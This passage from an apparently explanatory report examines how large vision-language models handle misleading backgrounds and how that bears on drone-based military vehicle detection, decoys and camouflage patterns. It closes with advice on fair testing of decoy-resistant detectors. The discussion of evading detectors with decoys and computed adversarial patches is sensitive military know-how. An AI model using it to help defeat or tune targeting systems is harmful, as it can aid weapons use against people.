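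Several recent results suggest that larger models trained on captioned pictures are harder to mislead with backgrounds. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP, an early and widely used model of this kind, resists misleading associations better than simpler classifiers, and that larger versions of CLIP do better than smaller ones. Janouskova and colleagues compared SigLIP2 with ConvNeXt, a smaller network trained in the traditional way on labelled photographs. When animals appeared on rare rather than common backgrounds, ConvNeXt's accuracy dropped from 87.3% to 71.6% and SigLIP2's from 92.0% to 82.4%.

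Even the smaller drop may overstate how much SigLIP2 depends on the background. The pictures come from a collection whose makers sorted them by how well CLIP did on them, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) warns that lower accuracy on the collection's harder half doesn't by itself prove reliance on background. When most of the background was cropped out, SigLIP2 still did 7.9 points worse on the "rare" animals, compared with 9.5 points on whole pictures. So most of the gap seems to come from something else, such as animals that are smaller or partly hidden.

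Other work is less encouraging. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures and found that even the best often relied on misleading associations. Further training on artificial examples helped with unfamiliar associations but lowered overall performance, the same trade-off Saha and colleagues found with pasted objects. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that such models may still fall back on the background when the object is missing or ambiguous. A vehicle a dozen pixels long under a net is highly ambiguous. *From What to How* also found that writing in a picture misled CLIP, a general-purpose model, more than it misled the simpler classifiers.

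Liezenga and colleagues ran the test closest to military use. Their footage of tanks, howitzers and other vehicles, from France and Norway, has never been public, so no model could have trained on it. They counted every vehicle as one class, which made the task easier than telling a tank from a lorry. Even so, the best detector reached an average precision of only about 30%, and all of them did poorly on small objects seen from the air. The team concluded that training on military pictures is "still crucial". Their models were small enough to run quickly, and a much larger one might do better. But the software on an attack drone has to fit a cheap onboard computer, and Kostiuk and colleagues report that many guidance systems use simple methods to avoid expensive hardware.

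There is no sign yet that general-purpose models have ended the cycle of deception and adaptation for small targets seen from the air. They may slow it, because a model trained on images of zebras, buses and painted ships is more likely to recognize a striped truck. The deceiver would then have to find stranger patterns or better decoys, and each would probably take more effort than the last.

### What a fair test should include

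To check a claim that a detector has overcome decoys or camouflage, an evaluator should first ask whether the test used designs that were absent from training. Testing on new photographs of a decoy used in training isn't enough, because the detector may have learned that decoy's seams or colour. The number of designs matters more than the number of pictures. If a detector rejects all of 20 unseen decoys, it could still accept as many as 14% of such decoys as real (at 95% confidence), however many frames of each were tested.

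The evaluator should photograph each decoy in several settings, including a believable position and an empty field, and photograph a real vehicle in the same places. A detector that rejects the decoy only in the field is still relying on the setting. If it also rejects the real vehicle there, it has just become more likely to reject vehicles in fields. The evaluator should report the shares of decoys and of real targets that the detector accepts at the same threshold, because the two retrained detectors in the strike example score equally well when tested only on decoys.

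Tests of patterns should include controls of the same size, such as a sheet of random colours or a single colour. These isolate the effect of the computed design and show whether a patch-removal program also blacks out harmless things like tarpaulins and road markings. A separate team that knows how the defence works should then try to defeat it, because a patch finder that is right 98% of the time can become almost useless once someone computes patches to evade it.

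Finally, some of the test should use full-size objects outdoors, filmed from the heights and with the cameras the army will use. Digital tests can rank designs incorrectly, as they did with the strips and roof patches for cars. An army that already owns vehicles, decoys and drones can run an outdoor test more easily than a university, though it has less reason to publish the result.
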